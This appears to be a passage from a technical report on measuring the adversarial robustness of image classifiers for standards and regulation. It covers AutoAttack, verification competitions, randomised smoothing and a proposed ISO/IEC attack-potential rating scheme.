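These conditions do not refer to architecture, but some architectures fail them. A spiking network fails the first condition if the evaluator uses its exact gradient, and the oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues fails the second because its units start in random directions.

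Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them if reliable standard tests for the excluded models appear. They preferred a reliable evaluation to one open to every defence. They write that adaptive attacks on models with zero gradients "can hardly be standardized".

This choice is sensible for a leaderboard, which can exclude models. A regulator has less freedom, because Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does not exempt high-risk systems whose gradients are zero. A standard based on AutoAttack would need a second test for such systems, and scores from the two tests would not be directly comparable.

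Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee a small measurement gap. A k-winners-take-all network meets them because it has gradients, contains no randomness and runs no optimisation loop. But Square Attack lowered its score by more than 10 points after the white-box attacks had finished, which is a sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, the score fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

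RobustBench has two safeguards against such cases. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and the leaderboard lists the lowest score from any attack, including attacks by outside researchers. Croce and colleagues welcome outside attacks partly to stop developers from adapting their defences to AutoAttack. A standard with a fixed test would have the same problem, since developers would know exactly which attacks it used.

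### Shortened versions of AutoAttack

AutoAttack is expensive to run on large models, so researchers cut it down. A paper from June 2026 provides an example. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the final layer of several leading models with one that classifies an image by its distance from a typical example of each class. Wang tested the models on a single graphics card with these changes to the procedure:

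| | Standard AutoAttack on RobustBench | Wang's version |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per gradient attack | 100 | 40 |
| FAB | Included | Left out |
| CIFAR test images | 10,000 | 2,500 |

Wang argues that most of the vulnerable images are misclassified within the first few dozen steps and that FAB is much less effective on these models than the other attacks. Wang was following an earlier paper that had already cut the later steps and FAB. A procedure can change in this way from one paper to the next without anyone proposing a new one.

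Wang estimates that the shortened version gives scores about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. The improvements claimed for the new layer range from 0.4 to 5.6 points. The smallest, on CIFAR-100, is a net difference of ten images out of 2,500.

Wang tested the original and modified models with the same settings, which would make the comparison fair if the cuts affected both equally. But the modified models contain a discrete choice that makes their output jump, so Wang made the altered images on two smoother stand-ins, one of them the original classifier, and then tried them on the modified models. The gradient attacks could therefore target the original models directly but the modified ones only indirectly. Wang also ran Square Attack directly on the modified models, which reduces this problem, but some of the improvement may still come from a larger gap between measured and actual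 robustness.

The new layer also bases its typical examples partly on the other images in the same batch, so the model's label for an image can depend on which images the evaluator processes with it. The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that a model classifies each image separately, so a test for this design would also have to specify which images go in each batch.

### More steps can reverse a ranking

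Using fewer attack steps can change rankings, because it can raise some scores more than others. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the number of steps affected scores very unequally across 42 pretrained vision encoders, networks that convert pictures into features for other systems to use. They added a simple classifier to each encoder and attacked it with PGD, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 200 while keeping the L2 limit at 0.25.

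When the attack took 10 steps, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. With 200 steps, it correctly classified only 8.4% of them, so the 10-step result was at least 51.7 points too high. The same increase in steps lowered the result for DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller vision transformer with different pretraining, by only 2.0 points. An evaluator therefore could not tell how many steps the attack needs just from knowing that a model is a vision transformer.

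Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points. The 10-step score did not help predict which ones. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

A measure that Huang and colleagues call drift was much more informative, with a correlation of 0.811. It compares the margin, the correct label's logit minus that of its closest rival, after attacks of different lengths:

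drift = (drop in margin after many steps − drop after one step) / drop predicted from the gradient at the original image

Suppose the margin is 3 and the gradient predicts that one step will reduce it by 2. One step actually reduces it by 1.5, and ten steps reduce it by 2.5. The drift is (2.5 − 1.5)/2 = 0.5. A high drift means that the extra steps reduced the margin by a lot relative to the gradient's prediction, so further steps may reduce it more. Huang and colleagues selected the 11 encoders with the highest drift, and all 11 were among the 17 that later lost at least 20 points. When they selected 11 by 10-step score instead, only five were.

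Most of these encoders had no adversarial training. Huang and colleagues also compared four robust encoders with standard versions of the same architectures, and the robust ones did no worse at 200 steps than at 10. That is reassuring for the models that usually appear on RobustBench, but the limit of 0.25 was small for these four encoders, which had large margins, and a larger limit might have shown a difference.

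A standard could use drift to decide which models need a longer attack. But low drift would not show that the attack had found every adversarial example, because an attack stuck in the same place after one step and after ten also has low drift.

### Curves over perturbation budgets

AutoAttack normally reports accuracy at one value of ε. An alternative is to search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image, as FAB does, and then count how many images the model still classifies correctly at each ε. Suppose the smallest changes found for five images are 0, 3, 6, 10 and 14 pixel levels, where 0 means the model was already wrong. Measured robust accuracy is then 80% without an attack, 40% at an ε of 8 and 20% at an ε of 12. Plotting this accuracy against ε gives a robustness curve.

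AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, uses such curves to rate attacks. It covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, about five for each attack on average, so naming an attack in a standard would not settle which code to run. To rate one attack on one model, AttackBench compares the area under its curve with the area under the curve that the whole pool produces together:

optimality = (B − area for this attack) / (B − area for the pool)

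B is the model's accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the ε at which the pool's curve reaches zero. If accuracy is 90% and the curve reaches zero at 10 levels, B is 9. If the area is 4 for the pool and 4.5 for the attack, optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 4), or 90%.

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues used this measure to build combinations of attacks. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the one that raises average optimality most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They built the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The table shows how much optimality varied among those 13.

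| Norm | AutoAttack | Combination with 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of all changes) | 96.3% to 99.2% | 98.3% to 99.2% |
| L2 | 93.7% to 99.99% | 98.4% to 99.95% |
| L-infinity | 98.3% to 99.7% | 99.1% to 99.9% |

These ranges are evidence on whether how well AutoAttack measures robustness depends on the model. Its optimality is fairly even across models for the L-infinity norm, which most research uses, and less even for L2. On one ImageNet classifier with an L2 limit of 3, AutoAttack measured 20.3% and the combination 15.5%, so AutoAttack's result was at least 4.8 points too high. On another model, both measured 7.4%.

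The comparison favours the combinations somewhat, because their attacks come from the pool that defines perfect optimality and because Scionis and colleagues estimated AutoAttack's curve from only about ten values of ε. At the usual L-infinity limits, AutoAttack was on average 0.2 points stronger than the 12,000-query combination. The pool also contains only white-box gradient attacks, which could all fail on a model with masked gradients.

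### Rankings that change with ε

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank models at ten values of ε. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

Some of these changes in rank matter little. At a very small ε, models rank much as they do by ordinary accuracy, and at a very large ε, most score near zero, so tiny differences decide their order. Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models whose L-infinity curves crossed beyond the usual limit.

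Other changes are substantial. At the usual L2 limit of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity attacks scored 70.3% and one trained against attacks in three norms scored 58.9%, but the second model scored higher at larger limits. The choice of norm can matter even more. The model that ranked first under L-infinity ranked in the bottom half under each of the other three norms in the study.

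True robust accuracy depends on ε, so a ranking can change with ε because one model is more robust to small perturbations and another to large ones. But true robust accuracy does not depend on the number of attack steps, so if the ranking changes with the number of steps, at least one of the scores was too high.

To avoid choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues rank models by the area under the whole curve. They divide this area by the area for an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the best real model in the group. By this measure the two CIFAR-10 models are almost equal, at 59.5% and 60.4%.

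This measure would be hard to use as a pass mark in a standard. A model's score could fall because someone added a better model to the group, although Scionis and colleagues reduce this problem by publishing a fixed group. The area also gives weight to large changes that may be irrelevant to the application, and it can hide poor performance at the limit that matters. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve is important for their purpose. Publishing the curve and setting pass marks at a few stated values of ε would keep the benefits without these drawbacks.

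### The best known attack and the unknown remainder

A measured curve, like a single score, is an upper bound on the true curve, and more queries can only bring it closer.

Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, they reject the new model, because further queries cannot raise its curve. They also conclude that the new model is less robust, which does not strictly follow, because a better attack might lower the established model's curve below the new model's. The conclusion is probably right in their example, where the difference is about 30 points at the usual limit, but it depends on the attack having worked about as well on both models.

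Agreement between different attacks provides some reassurance about a robustness score, although the attacks may share a weakness. Mądry and colleagues' network had between 44.3% and 44.8% accuracy under three of AutoAttack's four attacks, and combining all four lowered its accuracy only to 44.0%. For the k-winners-take-all network, the four results ranged from 20.4% to 79.3%, restarts reduced the combined score to 7.4%, and the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network of the same type to 0.16%. Such wide disagreement is a good reason to keep searching for a stronger attack.

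Croce and Hein could bound AutoAttack's error for only one network in the earlier table, the MNIST network. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 93.96%, and a mathematical proof had already established that at least 93.32% of the test images were robust. AutoAttack therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points.

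## Tests by proof: formal verification and randomised smoothing

An attack that finds nothing leaves open whether the model is robust on that input. A proof can settle this by establishing that no permitted change alters the label. If C is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which someone has such a proof, then

C ≤ R ≤ M

where R is true robust accuracy and M is measured robust accuracy. Researchers call C certified accuracy. For Croce and Hein's MNIST network, C and M were only 0.64 points apart.

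### The property and the methods in ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC published 24029-2, the companion to the draft on statistical tests, in August 2023. It describes how an evaluator writes the network as a mathematical function, states a requirement, and applies a formal method. ISO/IEC expects the method to give "a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result".

The requirement closest to adversarial robustness is stability, the extent to which a network's output stays the same while its input varies over a stated domain. For a classifier with logits z and an image with correct label y, it amounts to this:

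for every x′ in the region around the image, z_y(x′) > z_j(x′) for every wrong label j

The region might contain every image within 8 pixel levels of the original or, in an example from the standard, every rotation of a car by up to 5 degrees. ISO/IEC calls such a property local, because a proof for one image does not apply to images outside its region. A global property covers all possible inputs. It is easier to write down when each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, than when the inputs are pixels. An evaluator can also look for the largest region on which the output stays the same, instead of fixing the size in advance.

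A stability criterion must state at least the input domain, the output space and the expected property. To compare networks fairly, an evaluator must give them the same task, domain and objective. Neither list includes architecture, so the wording of the property does not depend on it.

The methods are another matter. ISO/IEC acknowledges that verification techniques "depend on their architecture" and treats four families separately.

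| Family | Distinguishing feature | Approaches that ISO/IEC describes |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | ReLU or similar functions, no sigmoid or tanh | Solve a set of logical constraints or an optimisation problem |
| Binarised | Binary activations | Translate the network exactly into a Boolean formula |
| Recurrent | An internal state that changes as the network reads a sequence | Check a simpler "shadow model", or bound the outputs |
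| Transformer | Self-attention, which weighs parts of the input against each other | Split each layer into linear steps, functions of one variable and self-attention operations |

Networks with SiLU or GELU are not piecewise linear, since these functions are curved. ISO/IEC describes most current networks as piecewise linear, which is doubtful now that transformers with GELU are so common. It calls self-attention the hardest part of a transformer to verify. The shadow model is an approximation, so a proof about it carries over to the real network only if the evaluator can bound the difference between them.

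ISO/IEC considers formal methods applicable to all types of neural network, but warns that they can be hard to scale. The claim of applicability is easier to defend because an inconclusive result still counts as applying the method.

### ReLU units: on, off or undecided

A verifier starts by computing bounds on the input that each unit can receive anywhere in the region. Each ReLU unit then falls into one of three groups:

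- If its lowest possible input is zero or more, the unit is always on and passes its input through unchanged.
- If its highest possible input is zero or less, the unit is always off and outputs zero.
- If its input can be either positive or negative, the unit is undecided.

If every unit in a network is either always on or always off across the region, the network is linear there, and finding its worst point is easy. An undecided unit has two linear cases, one for each side of zero, so n undecided units can require up to 2ⁿ cases. That is about a million cases for 20 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

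A tiny network shows how verifiers avoid checking them all. Suppose its only input x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and its margin (the correct label's logit minus the other label's) is

margin = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Both units are undecided. The crudest method bounds each unit separately. Each can output at most 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. A negative margin would mean a wrong label, so this bound doesn't settle whether the network is robust. But the two units can't both output 1 for the same input. If the verifier splits the region at zero, one unit is off in each half, and the margin is at least 0.5 in both, so the network is robust throughout the region.

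The verifier can also reach this answer without splitting, by using a straight line as an upper bound on each undecided unit's output. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when the verifier adds the two bounds, so the units together output at most 1 and the margin is again at least 0.5. In larger networks, this method usually gives a lower bound somewhat below the true minimum margin.

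An incomplete verifier stops after computing bounds like these, so it can fail to prove a true property. A complete verifier keeps splitting the unsettled cases and will find an answer if it has enough time. The usual method, branch and bound, computes new bounds after each split and drops every case they settle, which can eliminate huge numbers of combinations at once.

### Smooth functions and their bounds

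Splitting works so well for ReLU because each half is exactly a straight line. SiLU has no straight pieces, so a verifier has to enclose it between bounds. Between −1 and 1, for example,

0.5x ≤ SiLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.231

The verifier can only establish that the true output lies somewhere in this strip, and the uncertainty accumulates from layer to layer. Splitting the interval at zero gives two strips, each about 0.054 high, roughly a quarter of the original height. Further splits narrow the strips but never reduce their height to zero.

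For ReLU on the same interval, the strip between the best single lines above and below starts wider, at 0.5, but one split removes it completely. A smooth network can still be verified if its margin is positive throughout the region, because enough splits will make the bounds tight enough. But the number of splits needed has no simple limit like 2ⁿ, and it grows as the smallest margin approaches zero.

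Self-attention adds a difficulty because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The verifier must then enclose a curved surface over two variables instead of a curve over one.

### Results from the 2026 verification competition

The best public comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample scores 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150, and a timeout scores zero.

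*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track instances (94%). However, almost a third of the instances came from small text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, and the winner's results varied widely between types of network.

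| Networks | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected ReLU, aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Fully connected ReLU, text classification | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Fully connected ReLU, image classification | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Convolutional ReLU (VGG-16), ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual ReLU, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
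| ReLU with sigmoid and trigonometric functions, power grids | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Binarised, traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLU units each, yet three verifiers solved all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes per instance. These problems required far less work than the worst case of checking all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units.

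A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify either. The VGG-16 network has 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 properties, although some let only a few pixels vary. The two vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The perturbation limit was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Even so, the winner left 77 of the 200 instances unresolved after 100 seconds each.

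These figures can't be read as robust accuracy, because the people who proposed the benchmarks selected the instances. For the CIFAR-100 networks, they removed images that a basic bounding method could prove robust. For the transformers, they removed such images and nearly all those on which PGD with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. The selection also makes it hard to say how much of the transformers' unresolved share is due to their architecture.

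The power-grid results show that formal verification can work on networks with smooth functions. The winner, which can split smooth units as well as ReLU units, proved 62 of the 69 properties. Vibecheck, which came second overall, proved 60, and the next two tools proved 45 and 34. But in these networks ReLU layers make the predictions, and the smooth functions mostly belong to a component that checks the predictions against the physics of the grid. Verifying a deep image classifier with a smooth function in every layer is a different task. SiLU and GELU don't appear in the competition's list of network types, so the competition offers little evidence about the replacements for ReLU that Xie and colleagues and others recommend.

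Some of the tools are limited to particular architectures. Bright, which came seventh, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. Six tools settled at least one transformer instance, and only three settled any of the traffic-sign instances.

The search for counterexamples can also depend on architecture. For example, the three tools found 36, 22 and 1 counterexamples, respectively, on the traffic-sign networks. These networks use a sign function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so a plain gradient attack would have trouble with them for the same reason as with spiking networks.

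### Why "not proved" differs from "not robust"

If a verifier runs out of time on an image, the image may still be robust, or it may have a counterexample that the search missed. Both happened in the competition. On one image, α,β-CROWN gave no answer, while Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds. On another image from the same benchmark, Vibecheck gave no answer, while α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 481 seconds.

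The effect on a model's score can be large. Before the competition, that benchmark's designers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Four of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, assuming the verifier settled every other image.

| Network and L-infinity limit | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible true robust accuracy |
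|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, 2/255 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CNN-7, 8/255 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7, 8/255 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |

At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is 5.8 points higher than the wide network's. But the wide network had more than twice as many timeouts, and its true robust accuracy could be as much as 8.6 points higher than the standard network's. An evaluator who counted every timeout as a failure would rank the standard network first without knowing whether it was more robust. At 8/255, the possible ranges of true robust accuracy are much narrower but still overlap slightly.

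The choice of verifier matters for the same reason. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the competition, runs PGD, then computes bounds without any splitting. On a set of malware classifiers it did almost as well as the winner, proving 120 properties to the winner's 121. On the CIFAR-100 networks it found all 33 of the winner's counterexamples but proved no properties, while the winner proved 127. This was partly because easy proofs had been removed from that benchmark. Even so, reporting certified accuracy without the tool and its time limit is as incomplete as reporting measured accuracy without the attack.

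A standard that required proofs could safely count unresolved inputs as failures, since no model would then pass on an input without a proof. But this rule would favour architectures that are easier to verify, so a supplier might have to choose a ReLU network over a more robust transformer. Suppliers could also train their networks to be easy to verify. The four networks above were trained this way, and the standard network for 8/255 classified 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

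### Equivalent networks can be unequally hard to prove

A developer can make a proof harder without changing what the network computes. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input v that lies between 1 and 3 throughout the region, so the unit is always on. The developer can replace it with

ReLU(2 + ReLU(v − 2) − ReLU(2 − v))

The two inner units together give v − 2, so the expression equals ReLU(v) for every v. But v − 2 and 2 − v can each be positive or negative in the region, so the network now has two more undecided units.

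A program called Relusplitter creates test problems on this principle by turning a network into an equivalent one with more undecided units. Its benchmark in the competition had 120 instances, with a mix of original and rewritten networks. The two leading tools settled all of them, but PyRAT, which came third overall, settled 94 and Bright settled 82.

The original and rewritten networks have the same true robust accuracy, but a verifier with a fixed time limit may certify more images for one than for the other. This is the verification counterpart of the large-logit problem that AutoAttack's DLR loss corrects. The error is conservative, because a sound verifier can understate a model's robustness but not overstate it.

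### Errors in verifiers

That guarantee depends on the verifier being correct. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim of robustness is much harder to check. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the overall winner. The benchmark could not reveal a false proof because its designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its perfect result is weak evidence that verifying these transformers is a solved problem.

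Another benchmark includes counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks, to catch false proofs. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it, and even α,β-CROWN received one. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that others can check. A standard could then accept a valid proof from any verifier, just as it could accept a valid counterexample from any attack.

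Rounding is a further problem because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while deployed networks use arithmetic of limited precision. For the 2026 competition, the organisers ran every counterexample in a fixed version of the software and required its input to lie strictly inside the permitted region. They also created a separate category for counterexamples that miss the output condition by no more than 0.0001. These rules make the competition reproducible, but the organisers accept that borderline cases still depend on the implementation. A proof for a network in 32-bit arithmetic would not automatically hold after the network is converted to 8-bit arithmetic. The draft of 24029-3 covers this conversion separately.

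### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids most of these difficulties by never looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They start with any classifier f and build a new one, g:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every pixel value of each copy.
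2. Classify every copy with f.
3. Return the label that f gives most often.

Now let p be the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, then g gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32.

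The formula comes from a worst case. An attacker who moves the image also moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers with the same p, the one that loses the label fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's movement. Against that boundary, moving by a distance d lowers the probability to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, a movement of 0.2 lowers it from 90% to about 69%, and a movement of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, where the label stops being safe. The argument does not depend on how f computes its labels, so f can be a ReLU network, a transformer, a spiking network with no usable gradient, or a classifier that is itself random.

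An evaluator can only estimate p from samples, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound. Suppose f gives the leading label to 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. With an error rate of 0.1%, the lower bound on p is about 0.897, and the radius is still about 0.32. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the bound is

0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

and the radius is about 0.95. No image can get a larger certificate from that number of samples when σ is 0.25. Ten times as many samples would raise the ceiling only to about 1.09. The error rate applies to each image, so out of 10,000 certificates up to ten could be expected to be wrong.

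A larger σ raises the ceiling on the radius but makes the noisy copies harder to recognise, which lowers p. Developers therefore usually train f on noisy images. The network's design and training still affect an image's radius through p, as they should in any measure of robustness.

The choice of norm limits the method more severely. To cover every L-infinity change of 8/255 in a CIFAR-10 image, a certificate needs an L2 radius of about 1.74. This exceeds the ceiling of 0.95, so with these settings the method cannot certify any image at the usual L-infinity limit. A radius of 0.32 covers L-infinity changes of only about 1.5 pixel levels. The method is much better suited to the usual L2 limit of 0.5, for which a lower bound on p of about 0.977 is enough.

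### What the certificate applies to

Of the tests described so far, randomised smoothing comes closest to a single procedure that gives valid results for every classifier. It needs no gradients, bounds on individual units or adaptation to the classifier's design. The evaluator fixes σ, the number of samples and the error rate, then applies one formula.

The gap between the certified radius and the true one can still differ between classifiers. Suppose two classifiers each choose between two labels, and both have a p of 0.9, again with σ at 0.25. The first has a single flat boundary, and its smoothed version is robust up to exactly 0.32. The second gives the correct label inside a band between two parallel boundaries, with the image in the middle. Its smoothed version is robust up to about 0.41, but the formula again certifies only 0.32 because it doesn't account for the boundary's shape.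 Both certificates are valid lower bounds, but their being equal doesn't show that the classifiers are equally robust.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The original network f may give a wrong label after a tiny change to the image, even if g has a large certified radius there, because g is right whenever f labels a majority of the noisy copies correctly. A supplier who wants to rely on the certificate has to deploy g and run the network many times on every input. A regulator who wants to know how robust f is without smoothing needs an attack or a verifier.

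## Rating the attacker's effort: the ISO/IEC 25959 proposal

Attacks and proofs help estimate how many inputs a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Evaluators of smartcards and other security products usually want to know instead how much effort a successful attack would take. They express this effort in points and call it attack potential. An ISO/IEC working group wants to adapt this method to image-recognition models. A standard could then describe an attacker without naming an attack or an architecture.

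### How evaluators add up the points

The method belongs to the Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating the security of IT products. ISO/IEC 15408 contains the criteria, and ISO/IEC 18045 explains how to apply them. The current European edition of ISO/IEC 18045 is CEN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). A laboratory searches public sources for possible weaknesses in a product, tries to exploit them, and gives each attack points for five factors:

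- elapsed time
- expertise
- knowledge of the product
- window of opportunity, meaning the access to the product that the attacker needs
- equipment

The laboratory then adds up the points and looks up the total in a table of levels.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes a version with its own values in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft that was not yet legally binding when it appeared. This version replaces the window of opportunity with the number of cards the attacker needs and adds a sixth factor for special test cards. It scores each factor twice, once for developing and demonstrating the attack and once for repeating it on another card. For the second score, the laboratory assumes a different attacker has step-by-step instructions.

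Suppose an expert without any special test cards uses a laser to disturb a card's chip and recover a secret key. This attack is hypothetical, but the points used to rate it come from ENISA.

| Factor | Developing the attack | Points | Repeating the attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 3 | Three days | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the card | Documents under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 | Nothing beyond the instructions | 0 |
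| Access | 20 cards | 1 | 5 cards | 0 |
| Equipment | Laser workstation | 3 | Laser workstation | 4 |
| Total | | 14 | | 10 |

The sum is 24. ENISA gives no rating to a total of 15 or less. It rates 16 to 20 as Basic, 21 to 24 as Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 as Moderate, and anything higher as High. If this is the easiest attack on the card, the card resists attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential. If repeating the attack took ten days instead of three, the total would be 26 and the card would move up to Moderate.

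A product is only as strong as the easiest attack on it, but the laboratory can score only the attacks it has found or read about. If it scores those correctly, the lowest total is an upper bound on the effort an attacker needs, and an easier attack found later would lower the rating. Measured robust accuracy is likewise an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### The proposal for image recognition

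The British Standards Institution posted the proposal for ISO/IEC 25959 on a page inviting comments, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. The proposed standard would define an attack potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, intended for use in face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance.

The proposal is mainly meant to reduce the number of papers a laboratory has to consider when it searches the literature for attacks. About 2,750 papers published from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in the title, and hundreds more cover data poisoning and privacy attacks. Only 57 papers from the same period have "buffer overflow", a classic software weakness, in the title. A low-assurance evaluation should take no more than a few months, so the proposal would let the laboratory set aside papers whose attacks need more effort than the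 target level assumes.

The existing table in ISO/IEC 18045 has no guidance specific to deep learning. It also has four levels, while the EU's Cybersecurity Act has three (basic, substantial and high). The new table would express the five factors in terms deep-learning researchers already use, such as white-box or black-box access, GPU time, the minimum number of queries and how visible the change is. The proposal illustrates three levels of risk to the user.

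| Risk | Example | Attacks to examine | Attacks to set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Personal use that is not critical to security | Black-box attacks with little or no knowledge of the product | Attacks that train a model to produce altered images or patches |
| Significant | Automated checkout that recognises drinks and other items | Physical attacks demonstrated with real objects, such as a patch that makes an expensive item look like a cheap one | Most attacks that change only the digital image |
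| High | Object recognition for autonomous driving | White-box attacks with full knowledge of the training data, architecture and defences | None named |

For the highest level, the laboratory should also take promising digital attacks and make them work under real camera angles and lighting.

A checkout system could therefore pass without being tested against AutoAttack or any other search for small pixel changes. That is reasonable if thieves can alter the bottle but not the image file. However, the risk levels then differ in which changes the attacker can make, as well as in effort, so a rating at one level is weak evidence of how the same model would perform at another.

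Each level would also have to include the attacks from the levels below it. Black-box attacks appear at the lowest level, presumably because they need the least knowledge, but they are not always weaker than white-box attacks. The black-box Square Attack was the most effective part of AutoAttack against the k-winners-take-all network. A laboratory that tried only white-box attacks on a high-risk product could miss an easier black-box attack that works.

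The table is still at an early stage. In *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026), ISO/IEC's working group on security evaluation listed the project as a working draft, a stage before the drafts that national bodies vote on. In *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026), the group asked experts for further attack scenarios by 15 May, a revised draft by 12 June and comments by 31 July. It also asked for the first draft of a related standard, ISO/IEC 26160, on extending the Common Criteria to AI functions.

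The project's editor was due to speak on 1 October at the ICCC, a conference on the Common Criteria. According to the talk's abstract, *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (ICCC, 2026), the editors were still developing attack scenarios, and the talk would also cover language models and AI agents. A trial of the ratings on a model product was only a possible future project. The public proposal gives no point values, so it is too early to judge how well the table would work.

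### Turning computation and visibility into points

Points for an attacker's effort do not depend on the model's architecture. A month, a thousand queries or a graphics card counts the same against a convolutional network as against a transformer. But the existing smartcard point values would poorly suit attacks that consist mainly of computation.

ENISA classifies equipment mainly by purchase price, as standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000, and bespoke above that. A high-end graphics card counts as standard. An attack that takes 1,000 hours of computation (about 42 days) to develop on one such card scores 5 points for time and 1 for equipment. With 100 rented cards, the computation takes 10 hours and scores 1 point for time. If the laboratory treats the rented cards as specialised equipment, they score 3 points, so the total falls from 6 to 4 for the same amount of computation.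 Counting GPU time directly, as the proposal suggests, would avoid this.

The amount of computation may have little effect on the rating. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack on k-winners-take-all uses two million gradient computations per image, which would take a little over three minutes at an assumed rate of 10,000 a second. ENISA gives no points for attacks that take less than an hour, so once the code existed, this attack would get the same score for time on a single image as 40-step PGD.

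Visibility is harder to fit into the table because it describes the change to the input, and so belongs to the perturbation budget, while queries, expertise and GPU time describe the attacker's search. If the table adds them together, a conspicuous patch that takes an hour to make could get the same total as an invisible change that takes a month. A shop with a cashier watching might need to defend only against the invisible change, while an unattended checkout might be vulnerable to both.

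*RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring the risk of attacks on machine learning in autonomous vehicles, reports that one value could not represent the attacker's effort and instead interprets four values individually. This keeps information that a sum would hide, but a certificate or a law needs a rule for turning the four values into a decision.

### What counts as a successful attack

Success against a smartcard is fairly easy to define, because the attacker either recovers the key or does not. An image classifier fails on only some inputs, and at least one failure is usually very easy to find. Under AutoAttack, which anyone can download and run, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images, including those it gets wrong without an attack. If one wrong label counted as success, the network would get a very low effort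 rating.

An effort rating alone would not distinguish a model that classifies 44% of attacked images correctly from one that classifies 70% correctly, because an attacker with the same tool can quickly find a failure in either.

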